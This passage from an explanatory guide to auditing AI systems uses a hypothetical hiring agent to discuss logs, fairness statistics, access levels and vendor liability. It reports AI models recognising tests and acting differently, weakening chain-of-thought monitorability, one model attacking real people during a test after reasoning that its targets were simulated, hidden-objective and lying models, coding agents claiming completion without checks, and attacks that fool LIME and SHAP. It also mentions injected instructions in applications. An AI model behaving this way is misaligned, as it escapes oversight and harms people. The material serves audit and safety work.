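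The auditor compares the permissions the agent needs with those the company approved and those the agent's account actually has. The auditor should get the account's permissions from the live system, because a written policy shows only what the company intended. In a typical failure, the IT department gives the agent a copy of an administrator's profile to get the pilot working. An agent that only needs to read applications and update their status can then also delete them or open staff medical records.

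### Matching versions to approved changes

Each logged decision should include the model version, the pass score and the prompt (the written instructions given to the model). The auditor extracts every combination of the three from the log and looks for an approved change behind each one. Starting from the change register instead would miss any change that nobody had registered. Tortosa Illana and colleagues also check that authorised managers approve changes, that users test them before they go live, and that the company keeps its development, test and live systems separate.

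Suppose the log contains five combinations and the register accounts for only four. The fifth began on 9 June, when a recruitment manager added a sentence telling the agent to prefer applicants with recent experience. The manager saw this as just better wording, but it could disadvantage carers and people returning from illness. Such a change can go unregistered even at a company with strict rules for changing code, if it has no rules for changing prompts.

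The vendor's model update on 2 June was registered and had all the right paperwork, but the chief operating officer's approval was due to end if the model changed. Nobody told her about the update, so the agent made about 4,000 decisions in June without a valid approval.

### Repeating a sample of decisions

Re-performance means repeating a piece of work and comparing the results. Tortosa Illana and colleagues tell auditors to pick a past run at random and repeat it themselves. For the screening agent, the auditor should check the ordinary software and the model separately. The ordinary software applies the pass score and sends certain applications to a recruiter, so the auditor can recheck those steps for every decision and expect identical results. The model may score the same application differently each time, so the auditor submits each sampled application several times to the model version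 used for the original decision. Recruiters who can't see the scores then judge the same applications.

A small sample can miss a system's errors. If the auditor repeats 60 decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 5%, because a system with that rate would pass this test nearly one time in twenty.

Often the auditor can't repeat the decision, because the log contains the score but not the text the agent received, or because the vendor has withdrawn the old model. The auditor should report this as a finding rather than quietly test today's version instead.

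### Testing the human reviewers

Management will probably offer the override rate, the share of the agent's outputs that recruiters changed. A low rate doesn't show whether recruiters are reading the cases. To test this, the auditor can, with senior management's permission, add 20 fictional applications to the review queue, all from strong candidates and marked as rejected by the agent. If recruiters correct only six, they are missing most errors of this kind, whatever their training records show. The auditor then removes the fictional applications so that they don't distort the hiring statistics.

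The design may be the reason. If recruiters can agree with the agent in one click but need a written explanation and a manager's signature to disagree, most will learn to agree.

### Rehearsing the shutdown

The auditor should rehearse the shutdown without warning, on a busy afternoon and with the deputy in charge, so that the test is harder than the employer's own trial in May. The auditor then checks that the agent's account no longer works, that scheduled tasks have stopped, and that someone has taken over the applications in the queue. In a typical failure, the switch closes the recruiters' screen but the agent keeps working through its queue.

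The auditor also tests the fallback. If a recruiter needs five minutes per application, 200 applications a day take almost 17 hours, more than two full-time jobs. If the employer has nobody to do this work, its managers will hesitate to stop the agent when they should. Tortosa Illana and colleagues also look at whether the company has successfully restored an earlier version after a fault. This may be impossible if the vendor no longer offers that version.

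### Following an incident to its fix

The auditor should choose an incident from the complaints inbox rather than the incident register, which contains only what someone decided to record. Suppose the Irish applicant complained in April that the agent had invented a gap in her career. The records should show the cause, the fix, a new test and a decision about anyone else affected.

The vendor corrected the date format on 20 May, and the auditor confirms this by resubmitting her application. But the log contains 130 earlier applicants with dates in the same format, whom the agent rejected and nobody reconsidered. The employer had closed the case once the software worked. Tortosa Illana and colleagues advise auditors to pay special attention to recurring biases, since these suggest that the company isn't fixing the underlying causes.

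### What agents add

Most of these tests would suit any software that scores applications. The screening agent also sends emails, changes records and books interviews, but the Spanish work programme has no tests specific to agents.

An agent needs its own account. If it uses a recruiter's login, its actions will be logged as hers. When she leaves, the IT department must either cut off the agent or keep a former employee's account open. Each agent account should have a named human owner, an end date and only the permissions it needs.

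Permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. The agent has to read applications and send emails, but with both permissions it could email one applicant's file to another, for instance if someone hid an instruction in an application. The auditor therefore has to examine whole chains of actions, including what the agent read, which tool it used, what the tool returned and what the agent did next.

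The company must record these chains as they happen, because the agent may act differently if it is run again, and the calendar or database it consulted will have changed. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 real sessions of coding agents, which contained 20,577 tool actions. The agents marked 322 tasks as complete after editing files. In 186 of these cases (58%), the records showed no check of the work between the edit and the claim of completion.

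The agents requested 3,548 file changes, 40 of which never succeeded, but a log that recorded only the start of each action would show those 40 as done. The rates may differ for hiring, but an agent in any field can request an action that fails, so the employer should log both the agent's instruction to send an email and the email server's confirmation. Khan and Kumar K S also found text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 records, so the employer should restrict access to its logs.

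### Why the agent's own log is weak evidence

If the agent writes the log or can change it, the log is only the agent's own account of what it did. A log that the recruitment or IT staff can edit has a similar weakness. The auditor should find out who can add, change and delete entries, then compare the log with a system that none of them controls. If the log shows 9,400 rejections but the email server sent 9,443 rejection emails, 43 emails have no matching decision in the log.

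Companies can make later changes to a log easier to detect with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data, and changing a single character changes it. In Khan and Kumar K S's design, the computer calculates each record's hash from its contents and the previous record's hash. If someone changes record 500 from "rejected" to "referred to recruiter", the record no longer matches its stored hash. If they recalculate that hash, record 501 no longer matches its own, and so on to the end of the log.

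The prototype detected tampering and checked about 126,000 events per second. If each of the screening agent's 17,000 decisions produced 20 events, a full check would take about three seconds. The prototype omits message contents to protect privacy, but an auditor needs the application itself to repeat a hiring decision. The employer could store applications separately and put only their hashes in the chain.

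Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every hash, or delete the latest records and leave a valid chain behind. The employer can guard against this by copying the latest hash every hour to a system that neither the agent nor its operators can change. But a hash chain can't show that an entry was true or reveal an action that nobody logged, so the auditor still needs the email server's records.

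### Evidence that software can read

Test results often reach auditors in slides and reports, months after the test. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) propose instead recording results in OSCAL, a NIST format that describes security controls and test results in files that software can read. They add 16 fields for AI, including the measure, its limit, the reason for the limit and whether to log a failure, send a warning or halt the process. For the screening agent, one entry could set a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, give the reason for it and link it to the risk of discrimination.

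Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested the format on two systems. The first was a credit-scoring model with five controls, built from 1,000 records. The software flagged an impact ratio for age of 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50. The developers then corrected the training for gender but not for age. The age problem stayed in the file as an open item, which a summary slide might have omitted. The second system marks anatomical structures on CT scans, and the software produced 37 results across patient groups.

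The auditor would still have to read the numbers. For gender, the paper reports a ratio of 0.818, just above the minimum of 0.80, but its breakdown by group gives 0.787, which would fail. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The tests did not cover language models or the monitoring of systems in use. The lead author founded the company that maintains the software.

OSCAL files describe tests. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes files that describe what an agent may do, must not do and must refer to a person. For example, one rule could require the screening agent to refer every rejection for a management job to a person. An auditor could check that rule against all 17,000 decisions instead of a sample of 50. Any exception needs an approver, a reason and a time limit.

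Mavračić provides example cards for finance, healthcare and defence that have passed an automatic check for completeness and consistency. For instance, the check tests whether the company keeps its logs at least as long as the interval between reviews. A valid card doesn't prove that the agent obeys it. An agent that only reads the rules may break them, so separate software should block forbidden actions, and the auditor should test this by attempting a few.

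### When AI feeds the accounts

The screening agent hardly affects the employer's accounts, but an agent that classifies invoices or estimates bad debts does affect them. Tortosa Illana and colleagues have internal auditors search the inventory for systems that affect the accounts and check that someone reviewed their output before it was entered.

In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, issued a practice aid for external auditors. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the aid advises auditors to establish early how far a company's financial reporting relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. The aid also distinguishes AI from ordinary automation. When a fixed rule classifies invoices, an auditor can test a few and confirm that nobody changed the rule, but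 a language model's classifications require a larger sample or good evidence that people check the output.

The second part of the practice aid covers audit firms' own AI tools and states that auditors remain responsible for their conclusions. The AICPA still plans to add detail on two of the hardest subjects, assessing the risk of a material error and evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI.

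### How many internal auditors cover AI?

*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit departments now include AI in their plans and 90% use AI themselves. A webinar poll by the research company Gartner (2026) put use at 93% and found that 60% had no formal strategy for it. High use is weak evidence of audit coverage, because an auditor can summarise contracts with a chatbot without auditing an AI system. Even the 77% could include departments that only read the AI policy as well as those that trace a system in full.

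Optro's survey *Focus on the Future 2026* found that only 28% of leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. It also found that 63% of organisations had no formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI, which leaves their auditors with few criteria to test against. Optro, previously called AuditBoard, sells audit software and benefits when audit departments feel unprepared. In another survey, run by the IIA and Optro, fewer than 40% of respondents thought their departments were ready to detect fraud that uses AI.

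Some departments also have fewer people to do the work. Of 373 internal auditors, 18% said their staff had shrunk in 2025, up from 11% the year before, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*. The figures come from the IIA's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), a survey of heads of internal audit in late 2025.

There is less evidence on what the audits find. Klokner (2026) writes in *AI in the Audit Room* that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works, and that internal auditors often discover errors only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* that only 27% actually are. The size of that gap depends on how "audit-ready" is defined, but O'Bannon likewise describes organisations that have laid the foundations for AI governance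 and are struggling to put their policies into practice.

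## How can behaviour be tested when nobody can read the model?

The July audit shows whether the employer followed its own rules, but not how the agent will treat next month's applicants. Nobody can find that out by reading the model, which consists of billions of numbers. An auditor can still learn a lot by choosing inputs, recording outputs and working out how far the results apply to untested cases.

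### What a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor checks 300 of the agent's summaries and finds no invented qualifications. An agent that invents qualifications in 1% of its summaries would still pass this test about one time in twenty, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. So the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians generalize this as the rule of three, which says that after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

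| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The screening agent makes 100,000 decisions in about two years, so even if it passes all 300 tests, 1,000 applicants could still have invented qualifications, a failure rate of 1%. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the upper bound on that rate to about 1.6%. An auditor who dismisses the failure as a fluke and replaces the test can no longer claim the 1% bound.

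Testing is a poor way to rule out rare but serious failures. To be confident that the agent emails one applicant's file to another applicant less than once in 100,000 decisions, the auditor would need 300,000 tests without a failure, which is about as many decisions as the agent normally makes in six years. It would be easier to prevent the error by removing the agent's permission to attach files.

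The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor made the 300 applications by rewording 30 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests would, which would put the bound near 10%. Tests on applications from warehouse workers in spring are weak evidence of how the agent will handle call-centre applicants in autumn, or people who have started writing their applications with a chatbot. If the vendor fixes each failure and reruns the same 300 tests, a perfect score may show only that the agent now handles those 300. When someone updates the model, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier results came from a different agent.

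Small differences in wording can affect a model's behaviour more than testers expect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether 17 text models and 6 speech models would disclose that they were AI. When asked directly, the text models did so between 8% and 92% of the time. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. An auditor who writes every test application in the same tidy style could easily miss similar effects, since real applicants misspell words, upload crooked scans and leave boxes empty.

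### Calculating the impact ratio

Suppose the agent advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, below the 0.8 ("four-fifths") mark that US employment regulators have long used as a rule of thumb for which gaps to examine more closely.

The auditor also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. Together, the agent advanced 105 of 200 people, or 52.5%. If that were the true rate for both groups, the difference between two groups of 100 would typically vary by about 7 percentage points, a figure called the standard error:

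√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071

The actual difference of 15 points is about 2.1 times the standard error, so z is about 2.1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about one time in thirty. Analysts usually treat a z above 1.96 as statistically significant.

With 40 people in each group and the same selection rates, the agent would advance 24 men and 18 women. The impact ratio is still 0.75, but the standard error rises to about 11 points and z falls to about 1.3. A gap at least this large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The agent is no fairer than before, but the auditor has less evidence. A company could report "no significant difference" because it tested too few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size, it would need to test about 170 people per group.

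In a large sample, even a small gap can produce a high z. If the agent advanced 60% of 10,000 men and 58% of 10,000 women, z would be 2.9 but the ratio would be 0.97. The gap is probably real, but small. The ratio measures the size of a gap and z measures the evidence that it isn't chance, so a report should give both, along with the sample sizes.

Neither figure shows what caused the gap. The same 200 applicants might divide by job like this:

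| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Call centre | 12 of 40 (30%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
| Both | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

Within each job, the agent advances men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arises because more women applied for the job with the lower pass rate. This changes what the auditor should investigate, though the employer might still have to justify its tougher standard for call-centre work.

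A ratio of 1.0 can also hide unfair treatment. The agent might advance half of each group but choose well among the men and almost at random among the women, so that it rejects many qualified women and advances less qualified ones. To detect this, recruiters would have to judge a sample of applications without seeing the agent's decisions. The auditor would then compare the share of qualified women the agent rejected with the share of qualified men it rejected.

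*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes ways to alter an audit data set so that a system appears to meet a fairness measure. The auditor should therefore draw the sample directly from the decision log, particularly when a law such as New York City's requires the employer to publish the ratio.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor submits two versions of an application that differ in one detail, such as the first name. Since everything else is the same, a consistent difference in the results must come from that detail.

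Because the agent may decide differently on two identical applications, the auditor should first measure how often that happens. Suppose the agent gives different decisions on 6% of identical pairs. The auditor then submits 400 pairs that are identical except for a man's name on one application and a woman's on the other, and the decisions differ in 28 pairs, or 7%. Most of these differences are probably noise. But the agent favoured the man in 21 of the 28 pairs and the woman in 7. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eighty.

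Changing only the name gives much better evidence of cause than an impact ratio, but it covers less. It doesn't test whether the agent penalises career gaps, part-time work or membership of a women's football team, all of which can put women at a disadvantage, so an agent could pass and still have an impact ratio of 0.75. The auditor can vary these details too, but someone must then decide which are legitimately relevant to the job. Names can also suggest age, class or nationality, so the auditor should use several for each group.

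### Watching for drift

All these results describe the agent at the time of the test. To detect later changes, known as drift, the employer can rerun a fixed set of applications every week and track the agent's live decisions. If results on the fixed set change, the agent has probably changed, perhaps because the vendor updated the model without telling anyone. If only the live results change, the likelier cause is a change in the applicants, for example after a nearby warehouse closes.

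If the agent handles 1,000 applications a week and usually advances 40%, chance alone moves the weekly figure by about 1.5 percentage points. An alarm set at two standard errors, roughly 3 points, would go off two or three times a year even if the agent hadn't changed. At three standard errors, it would do so about once in seven years, but it would also miss more small changes. The company should compare each week's figure with the one from when it approved the agent, not with the previous week's. If the share of applications advanced falls by half a percentage point every week, the change never looks alarming from one week to the next, but after twenty weeks the agent advances only 30%.

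Small groups cause more false alarms. The employer's own records require a stop if the impact ratio falls below 0.8 over a month. Suppose a depot receives 40 applications a month from each of two groups, and the agent treats them alike and advances half. The ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance in roughly one month out of six. The employer could combine several months of data for small depots, but it would then take longer to notice a real problem.

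### When another model does the grading

People can't read thousands of summaries every week, so companies often have a second language model grade them. The second model makes mistakes too, and the auditor can correct for them only after people have graded some of the same summaries.

Suppose the grader catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 3% of sound ones. It flags 300 of 5,000 summaries, or 6%. If x is the true share of faulty summaries, then:

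0.80x + 0.03(1 − x) = 0.06

This makes x about 3.9%, or 195 faulty summaries. The grader caught 156 of them and missed 39, and its other 144 flags were false alarms. Reporting only the 6% flag rate would overstate the agent's failure rate by about half.

The correction is only as reliable as the human check it is based on. If that check included ten faulty summaries and the grader caught eight, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The grader may also do worse on some applicants, for example by mistaking genuine foreign qualifications for invented ones. If it uses the same model as the agent, it may miss the kinds of errors the agent makes.

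### Explanations from outside the model

Feature-attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input influenced a decision. The best known are LIME and SHAP. Both create altered copies of an input, record how the model's output changes, and fit a simple formula that gives each feature a weight. LIME counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. SHAP replaces some features with typical values and uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the output among the features.

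Simple scoring software might look only at experience and education and give a typical applicant a score of 50. One applicant's experience alone would raise that to 60, her education alone would raise it to 54, and together they raise it to 70. Experience adds 10 points if counted first and 16 if counted second, so SHAP gives it the average, 13. Education adds 4 points if counted first and 10 if counted second, so it gets 7. The two credits add up to the 20 points that separate her from the typical applicant.

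The altered copies are the weak point, because they often look unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this difference to disguise a racist classifier. Working with data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, they built a classifier that labelled defendants high-risk purely by race, then trained a detector to tell real records from artificial ones. The disguised system used race to classify real records and an irrelevant feature to classify those that looked artificial.

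When Slack and colleagues used one such feature, LIME ranked it as the most important for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of them. On real defendants, the version built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original classifier every time, and the version built to fool SHAP did so 91% of the time. They did the same with a credit classifier that used only gender, and gender no longer ranked first in 91% of LIME's explanations and 85% of SHAP's.

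An auditor who counted the LIME version's decisions instead of relying on the explanations would have spotted the bias at once. The model labelled every African American defendant, and no one else, high-risk, so the impact ratio for a low-risk label was zero.

Researchers have since tried to make the explanations harder to fool. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Florida experiment with nearly identical results, then multiplied each feature's LIME and SHAP values together. The combined method resisted the disguises better, but it was tested only against those designed for LIME or SHAP, not against one designed for the combination. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a measure that scored the correct explanation above the false ones in a repeat of the same attack. New attacks keep appearing, such as one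 in *The Unseen Hand* (2026) that subtly changes a model's outputs to distort both fairness figures and SHAP. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that an auditor who relies on after-the-fact explanations can be deceived even when every prediction is public.

These attacks require a dishonest developer, and most vendors probably aren't attempting them. Attribution methods are still useful for finding leads. If SHAP suggests that an applicant's postcode affects the agent's decisions, the auditor can change the postcode in 400 applications and see whether the decisions change.

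### The model's own reasons

The agent will also give a reason for a rejection if asked, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such reasons tend not to be the real ones. The auditor can at least check the stated reason. If the agent says it rejected an applicant for lacking a forklift licence, the auditor adds a licence to her application and resubmits it several times. If her score barely changes, the missing licence wasn't the real reason, or at least not an important one.

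Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can be better evidence because the model produces it while working on the decision. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that some misbehaviour will go undetected and that changes in how companies develop models could make the method less useful.

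Later evidence supports that warning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that, in AISI's tests of leading models before release, many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

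Visible reasoning can also be wrong. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

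An auditor should therefore give damaging reasoning more weight than reassuring reasoning. If the screening agent writes that an applicant "may soon have children", the employer has a serious problem, whatever the agent decided. But an agent that writes only about skills and experience may still be treating mothers differently. The employer may also be unable to see the full reasoning, since some model companies show customers only a summary.

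### Models that recognise a test

Every method so far depends on the agent behaving the same way in a test as it does at work. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". A 2025 study found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use nearly as well as people, though they overestimated how often they were being tested, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. That year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to its testers with "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025).

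Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is much less evidence on that. Anthropic had an automated investigator examine the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked a choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because readers can't adjust the test results without those figures.

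In paired tests at the research lab Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues kept the tasks the same but changed who the model appeared to be talking to. When the user seemed to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations, some models reported less confidence in their own behaviour and reasoned more often. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, so an auditor can't assume from the absence of such remarks that the model noticed nothing.

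The screening agent has fewer clues about who is asking, but 300 applications from the same template on a Sunday night would be a fairly obvious sign of a test. With senior management's permission, the auditor can submit fictional applications through the careers website over several weeks, then run the same applications in the vendor's test environment and compare the results. If they differ, the vendor's test results don't describe the agent the employer is using. The agent may have recognised the test, or the live version may have different instructions or settings.

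Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor of the screening agent can use both ordinary applications, to see how the agent usually behaves, and deliberately difficult ones, such as an application with hidden instructions, to see how it might fail.

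### What each kind of access establishes

Software auditors have long distinguished black-box access, which lets them only submit inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, which also lets them inspect the internals. Casper and colleagues applied this distinction to AI in 2024 and added "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code, design decisions and the developer's own test results.

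| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box:** inputs and outputs | That a failure exists, how common it is in cases like those tested, and whether one detail changes the decision | Failures that the tests missed, and their causes |
| **Grey-box:** some internal information, or the logs and instructions around the model | What the agent read and did in a particular case, or how strongly the model favoured one answer | Whether the fault lies in the model itself |
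| **White-box:** the model's numbers and internal activity, with the ability to retrain it | What information the model holds, how it responds to stronger attacks, and whether a little retraining brings back unwanted abilities | What many of the internal patterns mean |
| **Documentary:** data, code, methods and internal test results | Where a bias may have come from, whether test cases leaked into the training data, and what the developer already knew | Whether the documents match the system in use |

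A company that deploys another company's model usually has grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives this as the typical case, because the company holds the logs, instructions and records of actions but not the model's internals. Casper and colleagues, however, use "grey-box" for partial access to the internals, so auditors should report exactly what they received.

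*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the actual system. Someone who has read every document about the agent but never sent it an application knows only what other people say about it. However, the later evidence on test awareness makes it hard to defend the paper's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice.

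Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box tests mainly because such tests can show that a failure exists but can't prove its absence without further assumptions. White-box access offers another kind of evidence. For example, the auditor could remove names and pronouns from applications, then train a small program to guess each applicant's gender from the model's internal activity. If no program did better than chance, the auditor would have good reason to think that the agent isn't using gender in those cases. If one succeeded, the auditor would know that the internal activity contains information about gender, but not whether that information affects the score.

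Documents help auditors choose what to test. If the vendor's records show that it trained the agent on past hiring decisions from one country, the auditor can test early how the agent handles foreign qualifications. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can leave them as helpless as having none. An engineer who remembers why the team dropped a test might save the auditor weeks.

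*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that no single party sees everything. A company's own staff have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users may encounter behaviour that never came up in a controlled test. Complaints sent to the employer are therefore also a source of test cases.

### Experiments on access

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Three teams succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) attribute this success to access to the model's internals and training data, and report that the fourth team, which could only send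 the model questions, did not find the objective.

This experiment is fairly weak evidence that auditors need to see inside a model, though people often cite it as proof. Only one of the four teams had limited access. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for some other reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The teams also differed in their access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

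Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or making up citations, and trained all of them not to admit it. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each of several tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right.

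With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box technique, raised this to 58%. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools for reading or changing the model's internals did worse, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but lowering it slightly on models trained more strongly not to confess.

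Internal access may still be useful, because the investigator in these tests was a fairly small AI model that often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a tool pointed to features of programming tests, which were directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human expert might have done better. The "black-box" tests also allowed more access than most customers have, since customers usually can't make a vendor's agent continue plain text outside its normal format. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. It averaged 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

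Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor who can't see inside a model can compensate with more test data or computing power. They trained small programs to act as auditors on three tasks and found that the answer depended on the task.

The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' results, using 1,650 small models. More test cases and larger auditing programs helped most. Depending on the setting, more cases reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while access to the models' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor can already see.

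In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input than the one the auditor submitted. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however much data it had. Seeing more of the model's internal activity helped, probably because faking many layers of activity is harder than swapping one answer.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the chance that the auditor would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. But on kinds of lies that it hadn't trained on, even an auditor with full access and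 the most data averaged only 0.67. Deeper access sometimes lowered scores on these unfamiliar lies, perhaps because the auditor had learned the details of one kind of lie too closely.

These were controlled experiments, and the first two tasks used models far simpler than a screening agent. Still, they suggest what access the employer should negotiate with its vendor. To measure the impact ratio, it can accept black-box access and ask to run more applications. If it suspects that the vendor is answering its test applications with a different model, it should ask for access to the internals, because no number of test applications would settle the question.

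## How can a company check AI that it buys?

A company that buys an AI system rarely gets to see the model, the training data or all of the logs, but it is still accountable for what the system does. It can partly make up for this limited access by reading the supplier's audit reports closely, testing the system on its own cases and writing the access it needs into the contract. It should do this before signing, because it has much less bargaining power afterwards.

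### Who answers for bought software?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software from the US company Workday and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

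The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) let most of his case proceed. Judge Rita Lin restated the rule that employers cannot escape liability by handing hiring to someone else. She added that the company they hand it to may also be liable as their legal agent, even if its software does the rejecting. If a vendor's tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, employers who didn't know couldn't have intended it, so without a claim against the vendor nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But a spreadsheet company isn't liable when an employer uses its product to filter applicants unfairly, as Law and the Workplace (2024) explains, because a spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The screening agent does take part, because it rejects people on its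 own.

In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed. A vendor is directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, regardless of its customers' liability, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. In July Lin refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

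A vendor's liability doesn't remove the employer's. Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut statute has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

In the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026, Workday opposed nationwide classes that it said could include millions of applicants. It also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its reasons. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer switches on and configures the features. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. It argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers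 that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. That comparison proves little without the rates for each group, since most job applications end in rejection or silence. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Workday's customers should read its defence carefully, because if Workday persuades the judge that the employers made the decisions, the employers will have to explain them. They will also need to know which Workday features were switched on, and when.

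### What a supplier can show

When a buyer asks about an agent, the supplier usually sends documents. Besides an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the supplier's management system, these may include a developer's description of the model, an accountant's report on the supplier's controls (SOC 2), a certificate for AI agents (AIUC-1), and reports on security or bias tests.

| Evidence | Criteria | Tester | Period | Usual exclusions |
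|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system card | The model company's own choice | The model company, sometimes with outside testers | Mostly before the model's release | The vendor's instructions and software, and the buyer's jobs |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | AICPA's Trust Services Criteria | An independent accounting firm | One date | Whether controls worked over time, the model company's controls, fairness |
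| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same | The same | Usually 3 to 12 months | The model company's controls, fairness |
| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC's standard for agents | An auditor accredited by AIUC, with technical tests by AIUC | Tests at least quarterly | Agents the supplier left out, and performance on the buyer's jobs |
| Penetration test | A scope agreed with the supplier | Usually a security firm hired by the supplier | Often one to three weeks | The model company's servers and, often, attacks on the model itself |
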